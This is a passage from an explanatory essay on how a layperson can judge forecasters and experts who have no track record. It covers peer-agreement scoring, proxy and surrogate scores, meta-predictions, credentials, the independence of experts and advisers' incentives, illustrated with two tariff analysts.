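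### Where the tests let people through

A good score on a short test may not carry over to other tasks. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts gives a rough estimate of how much it does. Experts' calibration on short-term questions had a correlation of 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones. The correlation between their calibration on questions inside and outside their specialty was 0.39. So short-term questions predict long-term calibration about as well as the better reasoning tests predict forecasting performance, and questions from another field are a somewhat weaker guide.

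Even proven skill can fail to carry over to a new subject. In a forecasting tournament about risks to humanity, superforecasters and subject experts estimated how well AI models would soon do on three standard tests, and the models did better than nearly everyone expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the subject experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while the superforecasters had given them only 9%, 7% and 20%. The superforecasters' years of good results on world politics had not prepared them for these questions. A one-hour test that tries to predict such a record could hardly have been a better guide to their forecasts about AI.

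Candidates who know what is on a test can be coached for it. The Forecasting Research Institute has published its tasks for anyone to use, and the code includes the answer key to the matrix puzzles. Someone who has played the lottery game for an evening will do better at it, but there is no reason to think he will forecast better. To limit coaching, the owner can give the test in her office without warning and change the number of coins. The time limits also help, since five seconds is too short to ask a friend or a chatbot. Old tariff cases are harder to practise for, and a candidate who works through a hundred of them will have learned something the owner wants him to know.

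The owner could never write seed questions about whether a trade war will make the world poorer by 2060, because nobody has the answer, and a month's trial wouldn't help. She can still test the general abilities that go with good judgement, but she would have to assume that they carry over to this question. For research, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests having newcomers predict what a senior researcher will conclude after looking into a question properly. Their predictions can be marked within weeks, but the marks are only as reliable as the senior researcher, so the owner would have to know one she trusts.

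## Can other people's answers show who the expert is?

If the owner has no senior researcher to mark her analysts' answers, she can compare them with other people's. This rewards conformity to some extent, but people who know the answer to a question agree with one another, while people who don't can be wrong in many different ways. So she can learn something about who knows more by seeing whose answers agree with other people's, even if she has no idea which answers are right.

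### Counting agreements

Suppose twenty people in the import trade answer the same yes-or-no questions as Ana and Ben, without talking to each other. Ana agrees with one of them when both are right or both are wrong. If Ana is right with probability p, the average member of the group is right with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that they agree is

p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m) = (1 − m) + p × (2m − 1)

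When members are right 70% of the time on average (m = 0.7), someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with a random member on 66% of the questions, and someone who guesses agrees on 50%. The owner can see those percentages without an answer key and would correctly rank the expert above the guesser. When the questions fool most people and m is 0.4, the expert agrees on only 42% of the questions and the guesser still agrees on 50%, so the owner would wrongly prefer the guesser.

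Ana's and Ben's answers alone can't give her this evidence, because Ana agrees with Ben as often as Ben agrees with Ana. It takes at least a third person. Whenever Ana and Ben disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so a third person who is right 70% of the time will side with the correct one 70% of the time. The majority of eleven such people will do so about 92% of the time, so a fairly small group can work almost like an answer key.

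Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derived this relation and tested it on four existing datasets. They calculated each person's average percentage agreement with everyone else and compared it with that person's accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases each | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
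| Recognising melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political events | 90 Good Judgment Project members | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

If the scores are roughly normal, these correlations correspond to pairwise hit rates of about 70% for the mammograms and 82% for the rest. These rates are higher than nearly all those in the earlier sections, but they overstate how well the method works, because agreement and accuracy were measured on the same cases. Someone who guesses and happens to match a well-informed majority will usually also be right, so luck raises both scores. The researchers therefore also picked people by their agreement on some cases and checked their accuracy on others. Even the half with the most agreement did substantially better than average, and 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify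 them.

The owner could get thirty answers from each person in an afternoon, but she should choose the questions carefully. Of the 155 mammograms, 128 were of healthy women, so a radiologist who never reported cancer would have agreed with her colleagues on most of them and missed all 27 cancers. Likewise, if most tariff threats are never carried out, an analyst who always says "no tariff" will look well informed. A list with about as many threats that led to tariffs as threats that didn't avoids this problem.

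Shared sources are harder to deal with. Suppose six people in a group of ten copy their answers from the same newsletter, which is right 60% of the time, and the other four think for themselves and are right 80% of the time. Because the six always agree with each other, they agree with the rest of the group 80% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the four better forecasters. This happens even though the group's members are right 68% of the time on average. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when some subgroups' answers are more closely linked than others', though they saw no sign of this in their four datasets. In simulations, the method worked less well the more everyone's answers depended on the same opinion leader.

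The owner also can't tell from the answers alone whether the group is any good. Two people who are each independently right 70% of the time agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, and so do two people who are each independently right 30% of the time. She has to assume that most of the group do better than chance. That is usually reasonable for questions about their own trade, but it may not be for something that has never happened before.

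### Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Ana and Ben give probabilities, and treating both 51% and 95% as "yes" loses information. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues proposed replacing the outcome in the Brier score with the group's forecast. If the group says 60%, Ana's 70% gets a proxy score of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 and Ben's 40% gets 0.04, where lower is better.

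This works because a forecast's expected Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, plus an amount due to luck in the outcome, which is on average the same for everyone. If the group's forecast is right on average, proxy scores put people in the same order as Brier scores would in the long run.

Other people's answers can show who the expert is with less noise than the actual outcome. Suppose the true chance of a tariff is 70%, and Ana says 70% while Ben says 60%. If we judge them by the outcome, Ben will look better 30% of the time. Ana will look better whenever we compare them with a group forecast above 65%, because her answer is closer to it.

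A plain average of people's forecasts is usually too cautious to stand in well for the truth. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, but nobody knows which. Two people each toss it once in private and get heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 68%. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%, so the average of the two forecasts is too low. The researchers therefore pushed the group's average m towards 0 or 1 with the formula m² / (m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 60% into 69%.

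They tested the method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, using only forecasts from each question's first week. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. Proxy scores on 30 questions picked the forecaster with the better real Brier score on 30 other questions 65% of the time. Real Brier scores on the first 30 questions did so 71% of the time.

Since 30 real outcomes sometimes favour the worse forecaster, the researchers also estimated how often each method picked the truly better one. Two sets of real scores agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 71% agreement implies that each is right 82% of the time. The same reasoning gives 73% for proxy scores. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than real ones, presumably because they are less noisy. With more questions, they did worse because extra questions don't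 average out the errors in the group's forecast.

In a later test, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that proxy scores for 515 forecasters had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on other questions (a 70% hit rate). This was the highest for any measure that didn't need outcomes, while scores based on actual outcomes reached 0.74. When they used only people's first forecasts on each question, the proxy scores' correlation was still 0.52 (67%), the relevant figure for an owner who asks once in January.

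Forecasters in that tournament answered at different times, so some had seen more news than others. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) avoided this by having everyone forecast at the same times. Their 175 forecasters predicted 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when the researchers split the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways, proxy scores on one group had an average correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on the other, a hit rate of about 65%.

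The method was better at finding bad forecasters than at ranking good ones. In slides on the same project, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) report that choosing people by these scores mainly reduced the chance of large errors. A single person with a top score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. So if the owner can pay for only one adviser, choosing by these scores can give her much of the benefit of asking a crowd.

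Another approach, surrogate scoring, tries to correct for the group's errors. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes it alongside proxy scoring. Suppose the owner uses a trade paper's prediction as a provisional outcome and knows that the paper is wrong 20% of the time, whichever way it predicts. She calculates each analyst's Brier score twice, once as if the paper were right and once as if it were wrong, and combines them:

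(0.8 × score if right − 0.2 × score if wrong) / 0.6

If the paper predicts a tariff, Ana's 70% forecast gets (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.04. If it predicts none, she gets 0.62. If a tariff does come in, the paper would have predicted it 80% of the time, so her average score would be 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.09, the same as her real Brier score. The correction works on average as long as the paper's errors are unrelated to Ana's. But the owner needs to know the paper's 20% error rate, and without past outcomes she has to estimate it from other people's answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scores matched real scores slightly better than proxy scores did across 14 datasets.

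Neither method works well if the analysts know about it and want a good score. Ana may believe 70%, but if she expects the group to say 50%, she can expect a better score by saying 50% too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted the box office revenues of Australian films and earned more the closer they came to the median answer. They did better than random guessing, but much worse than when the researchers scored them against the actual revenues. The owner should collect forecasts before anyone sees the group's answers, and keep quiet about how she will use them.

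### Asking what the others will say

People can also predict what others will answer. These predictions, called meta-predictions, can help the owner when the majority is wrong.

The best-known use is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and two colleagues published in 2017. Each person in a group says whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicts what share of the others will say yes. If 65% say yes but the average prediction is 75%, then "no" got 35% when people expected 25%. The rule picks "no" because it is more popular than the group predicted, and "no" is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg.

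If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90% of people would say so. The capital is actually Harrisburg, but 65% still say Philadelphia because they have heard of it and not of Harrisburg. People who aren't sure which city is the capital will predict a vote for Philadelphia somewhere between 65% and 90%, so the average prediction is higher than the actual vote of 65%. If Philadelphia *were* the capital, the vote would be 90% and would exceed the average prediction. The method works because the vote differs from the average prediction in the direction of the truth.

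This can work even when the majority is wrong, as long as "yes" would get more votes if it were true than if it were false, and people know roughly how others would vote in each case.

The owner wants to pick a person, and the rule only picks an answer. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, come closer by weighting each forecaster in proportion to the gap between her own forecast and her meta-prediction, which is her estimate of what others will forecast. A forecaster has reason to expect others to disagree with her if she has private information, but not if she knows only what everybody knows.

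Suppose Ana forecasts 70% and expects the others to average 45%, while Ben forecasts 40% and also expects 45%. Ana's forecast is 25 points from the average she expects and Ben's is 5 points from his, so Ana gets five times Ben's weight. The combined forecast is then 65%, compared with a simple average of 55%.

The researchers tested this on 500 true-or-false statements from American school science, such as "Omnivores only eat meat". They recruited 500 people online, excluded 41 who admitted cheating, and gave each person 100 statements from five levels of difficulty. They scored the combined forecasts out of 100, with 75 for a forecast of 50% on every statement. The weighted forecasts, which were pushed towards 0% or 100% much as in Witkowski and colleagues' study, beat the simple average by 6.6 points and the best rival method by 3.4. The gains were small on the easiest statements, where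 nearly everyone knows the answer.

This shows that the weights improve a group's forecast, but not necessarily that they find the best individuals. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) provides some evidence on individuals. It develops a related method and finds that people who were right more often on similar problems contributed more to the method's final answers.

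A crank who is certain of a theory and knows that everyone rejects it also has a very large gap, so Martinie and colleagues' formula will give him more weight than anybody else. Their model assumes that private information is real evidence and that some people have better evidence than others, which the owner can't check from the gap.

### Are people who predict others well right more often?

Accurately predicting other people's answers may be a sign of knowledge. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues analysed the answers of 89 people to 50 statements of the form "Chicago is the state capital of Illinois". Each statement named the state's largest city, and only 17 were true. When someone's estimate of the group's average answer was ten points further off, they were about 8 percentage points more likely to be wrong about the capital.

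They turned this into a rule that separates the people who say "true" from those who say "false", averages each side's meta-predictions, and chooses the side that came closer to the group's actual average. In their example, six people give an average probability of 60%. The four who say "true" expected 75%, and the two who say "false" expected 55%, so the rule picks "false". It got 2 of the 50 statements wrong, while a majority vote got about half wrong.

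But the 8 points come from an analysis that holds both the person and the question constant. It shows that the same person tends to be right on the questions where she predicts others well. To conclude that Ana is a better forecaster than Ben because she generally predicts others better, one has to compare people with each other. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong connection between forecasting well and predicting others well in a study of 1,010 people.

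Laypeople also seem to understand this sign. In an experiment with about 800 people, Zhang and colleagues told some of them which side had predicted the others better, and told the rest what the majority thought or which side was more confident. The first group improved their own estimates most. They also improved more than people who got the same advice but believed it came from a coin toss, so they weren't just following whatever they were told.

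### From capitals to forecasts

Somebody in a large group knows for certain that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody can be certain about a future event, such as whether a tariff will come in. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on events that hadn't happened yet.

| Predictions | Majority vote right | Surprisingly popular rule right |
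|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Same games, best fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule helped a little when the people knew the subject, but among all the football students it did worse than a majority vote. Among the best football students, it gained two and a half games out of 216 (a tie counted as half), which could easily be luck. In these studies, statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight did better than the rule every time.

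For the owner, this suggests using meta-predictions mainly for questions whose answers someone already knows, such as whether the ministry has drafted the tariff order. When the answer depends on decisions nobody has made yet, better-informed people know only slightly more than the others.

### The newcomer who is right when everyone else is wrong

Suppose that Ana and Ben each judge 100 tariff threats, and that most people in the trade are right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Ben always sides with the majority, so he is right 80 times. Ana is right 90 times, on 72 of the threats the majority gets right and 18 of those it gets wrong. She agrees with the majority only 74 times, on the 72 threats they both get right and the 2 they both get wrong, while Ben agrees with it all 100 times. Judging them by agreement with the majority, the owner would conclude that Ben is much the better analyst.

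Someone who always sides with the majority has the highest possible similarity to it. We can therefore use similarity to find people who are nearly as good as the group, but not to recognise someone who is better. Kurvers and colleagues saw this in their data, where similarity was associated with accuracy only on cases that the majority got right.

Proxy scores have the same problem. If the field's consensus is 40% when the true chance is 70%, Ben gets a perfect score of 0 for saying 40%, while Ana gets 0.09 for correctly saying 70%. More questions of this kind will only make the owner more confident in her mistake. In the tournament where superforecasters underrated AI progress, a newcomer who had given the actual results an 80% chance would have looked like one of the worst forecasters.

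The owner may not be able to use confidence to identify someone who is right when the majority is wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested whether following the more confident of two people improves results. It generally helped when most people were right, but when most were wrong, it gave worse results than following the better individual. People's confidence depended on how many others would give the same answer, rather than on whether the answer was correct.

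Asking people to predict each other's answers gives Ana a better chance. If she says 70% and expects the others to say about 40%, and they do, the owner learns that Ana knows what the field thinks and disagrees anyway. If she expects them to say 70% too, she may have missed something everyone else knows. An accurate prediction rules out ignorance of the field's view, but the crank would pass the same test.

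The surprisingly popular rule can favour an answer given by a small minority, but seldom one given by a single person, so the owner will usually need other analysts to agree with Ana before concluding that she is right. Suppose that 12 of 40 analysts expect a tariff, and that the average prediction was that 15% would. Since 30% do, the rule favours a tariff. If only Ana expects one, her view has 2.5% of the votes, and the rule favours it only if the average prediction was below 2.5%.

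The rule also depends on the majority not knowing how many people disagree. If a newspaper has reported that 30% of analysts expect a tariff, everyone will predict 30%, and neither answer will be more popular than predicted. So the rule works best for information that a few people have and most haven't heard about, and worst for long public disputes in which each side knows the other's numbers. People also have to answer honestly. Twelve friends could make "tariff" look surprisingly popular by agreeing to give that answer and to predict that nobody else will.

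When no one else shares Ana's forecast, the owner can ask her what she knows that the others don't. If Ana points to a court ruling that the trade press ignored, the owner can show it to three analysts who said 40%, without telling them what Ana thinks, and ask for new forecasts. If they move to 60%, Ana probably knew something they missed. If they already knew about the ruling and stay at 40%, Ana and the field disagree about how much it matters, and the owner can't tell from their answers who is right.

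## What are credentials, endorsements and expert agreement worth?

Suppose Ana studied under a professor who has published tariff forecasts for fifteen years and who recommends her. Ben has a degree from a better-known university, and several other analysts agree with him about the tariff. Such evidence is easy to get, and employers, patients and courts rely on it all the time, but the owner can't tell from it how good Ana's or Ben's own forecasts are.

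### Trust passed from teacher to student

Goldman argues that a layperson doesn't have to verify every expert. If a professor's results show that he knows his subject, the people he trained have plausibly learned much the same knowledge and methods. He can also assess people he didn't train, so his recommendation is some evidence about them too. A few verified experts can therefore justify some trust in many others, including young experts with no results of their own.

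The owner should trust people less the further they are from the verified expert. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecaster's record on about 56 questions had a correlation of about 0.87 with underlying skill. Suppose, as an invented figure, that teachers' skill has a correlation of 0.4 with their students' skill. If a teacher's record is related to his student's skill only through his own skill, the correlation between that record and the student's skill is the product of the two, 0.35. An owner who chose between two newcomers by their teachers' records would then pick the more skilled one 61% of the time. For those students' own students, the correlation would be 0.14 and the owner would pick correctly 54% of the time.

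Goldman adds that some experts teach better than others, put more effort into it, or certify their students more strictly. To see why strictness matters, suppose the professor recommends 95% of his good students and 85% of the rest. If the owner starts out 50% confident that Ana is good, his recommendation raises her confidence to only 53%. If he recommends 60% of the good ones and 20% of the rest, it raises her confidence to 75%. So before she relies on his praise, she should ask him how many of his last ten students he would have recommended. A degree from a department that fails almost nobody is weak evidence for the same reason.

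Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they consider established. Ana's degree therefore shows that her teachers think she has learned what they know. If they are wrong about trade, she will probably be wrong in the same way, and strict examinations won't help. A demanding school of astrology could produce graduates who agree closely with their teachers but can't predict anything.

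Somebody in the chain therefore needs results that an outsider can check. Goldman gives mental health care as an example of a field where this is in doubt, citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose 1994 book *House of Cards* questioned whether the profession has the expertise its many credentials suggest. Even if patients get better, that doesn't show that the credentials identify the people who help them.

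From 1923 to 1993, the main test for scientific testimony in American courts was whether the method behind it had "gained general acceptance" in its field. An unreliable method could pass that test if everyone in the field trusted it. Since 1993, acceptance has been one of several criteria, alongside peer review.

### A teacher and two students

Other analysts agree with Ben, but ten experts' opinions are not always much stronger evidence than one expert's. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking the followers.

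He uses Bayes' rule to show when a second opinion is useful. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance of a tariff, and Ana's professor, who is right 70% of the time on such questions, predicts one. The owner's confidence should rise to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Two of the professor's students then make the same prediction. For each student, the owner should multiply the odds by the chance that the student would agree if the professor were right, divided by the chance that the student would agree if the professor were wrong.

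| How the students reach their view | Chance each agrees if the professor is right | Chance each agrees if he is wrong | Owner's confidence after both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the professor | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Repeat him 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Check his reasoning and sometimes catch a mistake | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Work separately and are right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 93% |

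The table assumes that the two students don't influence each other. Goldman calls a student like those in the second row a "non-discriminating reflector". He sometimes disagrees with his teacher, so he may look independent, but his agreement is worth nothing because he would agree just as often if the teacher were wrong. The students in the third row depend heavily on their professor, but their agreement is still useful, so full independence isn't necessary.

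Students who always repeat the professor are also right 70% of the time, so the owner wouldn't notice anything wrong from each person's track record alone. She would have to compare their mistakes and notice that all three were wrong about the same questions.

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Students who check the professor's reasoning disagree four times as often when the professor is wrong as when the professor is right, so if one of them says there will be no tariff, the owner's confidence in the professor's forecast falls from 70% to 37%. If Ana's forecast differs from her professor's, the owner should ask both of them why.

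A simple count can also favour the wrong side. Suppose ten analysts who all rely on one newsletter predict no tariff, while three who work separately predict one. If the newsletter and each of the three are right 70% of the time, the chance of a tariff is 84%. Similarly, Goldman wouldn't think a layperson justified in siding with scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

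The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to, which would let a layperson count the experts on each side. Goldman disagrees because people who work in the same field very often influence each other, or are influenced by the same third person. He thinks a layperson can still have reason to believe that an expert reached his view at least partly on his own. The expert may have used different evidence, such as a separate experiment, or he may have started from a colleague's argument, looked for objections the colleague had missed, and found that none of them worked.

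The owner can ask about this. If an analyst who agrees with Ben has read the tariff law and called two customs officials, his agreement is stronger evidence than that of someone who read Ben's memo and liked it. Levy doubts that laypeople can judge independence well enough, and the owner can't know who reads the same newsletter unless they tell her.

### Degrees, citations and fame

Credentials are easier to test than independence, because researchers can compare them with people's accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that better-educated volunteers in one forecasting tournament were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.13, for a 54% hit rate). The correlation was only 0.03 among people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Among the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, having an advanced degree was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.01).

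Citations do little better. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if ten of her papers have at least ten citations each. In one study where people predicted scientific results, the correlation between h-index and forecasting accuracy was 0.15, which means the person with the higher h-index would be the better forecaster in about 55% of pairs. In another study, h-index made no difference. That study also asked physicians to predict whether drugs would work in clinical trials. Those who worked on a trial were slightly worse at predicting its result than outside observers, though the difference could be due to chance.

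Reputation can even be a bad sign. Among Tetlock's political experts, fame was linked to overconfidence, as described earlier, and Atanasov and Himmelstein also report a correlation of 0.26 between overconfidence and how often the media mentioned an expert. Experts who rated their own expertise as more relevant to a question were hardly better calibrated (a correlation of 0.09). Journalists presumably call people who give clear, confident answers, so fame may partly reflect how clearly and confidently someone answers.

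These figures compare people who had all chosen to take part in forecasting studies, and most of the questions were about world politics, where few degrees teach much that helps. They don't show that training is useless, and degrees are still worth checking when choosing someone to perform an operation.

### What colleagues think

Colleagues might know things about each other that a CV leaves out. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected they and everyone else would do on test questions. They answered five to ten factual questions about their own field, discussed the answers and then answered again in private.

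People largely agreed about who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from the others, even though at some workshops most participants hardly knew each other and had heard each person speak for only about a minute. Participants gave higher ratings to colleagues with more years of experience, and at some workshops to those with more publications or better qualifications.

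The ratings didn't reliably predict who would answer well. In the first round, higher-rated people did better in four workshops and worse in two, and no correlation was statistically significant in either round. But groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect a weak effect. The average of the six correlations, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 in each round, which means the higher-rated of two people would do better about 56% of the time. There were so few questions that luck strongly affected people's scores, so the link between ratings and real knowledge may be somewhat stronger.

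Colleagues' opinions seem about as useful as the typical substitute for a track record, but they may add little to what the owner already knows. If a colleague rates Ana highly because of her degree and publications, the owner is counting the same CV twice. The owner should ask people who endorse Ana what they have seen her do. Someone who has worked with Ana for a year may know how she reacts when she is wrong.

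Burgman and colleagues also compared the highest-rated person's answers before discussion in each workshop with the group's average answers afterwards. The group average was about as good or better in every workshop but one. This comparison favours the group, because discussion improved the average accuracy of all six groups.

### Counting early papers

Newcomers in research often have a few publications, and universities have to decide what those are worth. Lindahl and Danell (2016), in *The information value of early career productivity in mathematics*, studied 451 number theorists. They tested whether the number of papers each person published in the first five years of their career predicted who would publish most in years eight to twelve.

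The number of early papers predicted mathematicians' later productivity, and did so best for the most productive. If you took one mathematician who ended up in the top tenth and one who didn't, the first would have had more early papers about 82% of the time. The figure was 75% for the top quarter and 69% for the top half.

Choosing people this way still produces many mistakes. Lindahl and Danell calculated a cut-off of seven papers in the first five years for finding the future top tenth. It selected 77% of the people who later reached the top tenth, but also 23% of everyone else. Since there are nine times as many people outside the top tenth as in it, only 28% of those selected belonged there. In a group of 451, that is about 36 of the roughly 130 people selected.

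A stricter cut-off of eleven papers raises the share of correct picks to 48% but misses more than half of the future top tenth. The low cut-off is better for deciding whom to interview, and the high one for deciding whom to give a permanent job. Predicting who won't reach the top tenth is much easier, as 97% of those with fewer than seven papers didn't.

The number of co-authors and publication in prestigious journals didn't improve the prediction. The study also left out anyone whose publishing career lasted less than twelve years, so it doesn't show how well early papers predict who will stay in mathematics. The outcome was the number of papers published, which measures how much somebody works. A prolific number theorist isn't necessarily a better judge of which conjecture is true, and Ana could write twenty reports on tariffs in a year without getting better at predicting them.

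### What grant reviewers can see

Peer review of grant proposals is a large natural test of expert endorsements. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. But a reanalysis found that scores were useful mainly for identifying the top 2%. Among the best 20% of grants, they picked the more successful of two only about 54% of the time. The agency's funding cut-off usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%, so reviewers can hardly tell grants apart in the range where most close funding decisions are made.

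Even the success of the top 2% may not show that the reviewers judged well. Well-known scientists tend to attract more attention and resources, which could explain both their high scores and their citations.

Other evidence is mostly negative. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* (2018) found almost no correlation between review panels' scores for 117 research groups and the groups' later publications. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* (2023) summarises a larger analysis of 42,905 reviews of 13,303 applications, in which reviewers' scores had hardly any correlation with what applicants published during the grant. The best predictors were past publications and citations, which a newcomer has few of.

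Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues were more positive in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (2014). They found a moderate correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations in a programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications.

Agencies fund the proposals that reviewers like, so none of these studies can show how the rejected ones would have turned out. If reviewers are good at recognising hopeless proposals, most of their skill won't show up in the results. The owner could have a trade economist read both analysts' memos, but he will probably be better at spotting a bad memo than at choosing between two good ones.

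### A good record in another field

Sometimes a person has a track record, but in a different subject. For example, the owner might be able to hire either a superforecaster who has spent years predicting elections and wars or a trade specialist whose forecasts nobody has scored. Either could be a newcomer to her question.

The tournament about risks to humanity, in which superforecasters underrated AI progress, tests a similar choice. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who also answered questions about climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which means a random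 member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. This gap could be due to chance.

Both kinds of participants did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So a good record elsewhere and knowledge of the subject helped about equally. But individual forecasters of either kind did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the best and worst groups.

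The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology. Besides the three tests described earlier, they gave a probability of 8.6% to the gold-medal performance that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. But the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, when the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

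The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. This may be because people who believe in a technology are more likely to work on it, or because they talk mostly to others who believe in it. The experts' optimism was closer to the truth for AI, but that may not mean the AI experts understood their subject better than the climate experts understood theirs.

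The researchers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on the long-term risks to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of those risks were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't favour either side. Accurate short-term forecasters may still be better at judging what will happen by 2100, since nobody knows yet who is right about that.

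AI experts also did better than superforecasters in more recent forecasts about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

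Experts also made some of the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The researchers had read the same papers and seen the same trends, so their errors were hardly independent, and the survey was weaker evidence than its size might suggest.

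Todd's scoring is less systematic than a tournament, and he scored his own forecasts along with everybody else's. The results also depend heavily on AI having improved faster than most people expected. Someone who assumed fast progress would have done well on many of these questions at once, so ten good forecasts of this kind may be closer to one success than to ten. Similarly, if an analyst correctly predicted eight tariffs because she judged one government correctly, her record may not be much of a guide to her forecasts about the next government.

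## What do an adviser's incentives and willingness to bet reveal?

Even an adviser who knows her subject may have reasons to say something other than what she thinks, so Goldman lists interests and biases as a separate kind of evidence. He thinks that if the owner has excellent evidence that one analyst is biased, none that the other is, and no other reason to prefer either, she is justified in trusting the second one more. Interests and biases are often among the easier things for a layperson to discover. The owner can learn that Ben's brother rents out warehouses without understanding trade politics.

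Interests can distort an opinion without anyone lying, as when an expert witness hopes the same side will hire her again. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Some of that gap may arise because companies pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look good. But suppose that both groups study equally good drugs, that the nonprofit conclusions are all correct, and that company studies never reach an unfavourable conclusion about a good drug. Then 38 of every 100 drugs deserve an unfavourable conclusion, but only 5 get one from company studies. Of the 95 drugs that company studies favour, 62 deserve it. A favourable company report would therefore raise a reader's confidence in a drug only from 62% to 65%, while an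 unfavourable one would show that the drug deserved it. Similarly, the owner should listen if a freight agent who earns a commission on early shipments tells her to wait.

Sometimes an adviser's incentive comes from how people get promoted. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) compared stock analysts' earnings forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage house, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their colleagues also did better. When an analyst's firm had underwritten the stock, meaning it had helped the company sell its shares, accuracy mattered less and optimism more. Ana and Ben depend on the owner for promotion, so she should consider whether she has let them know which answer she hopes for.

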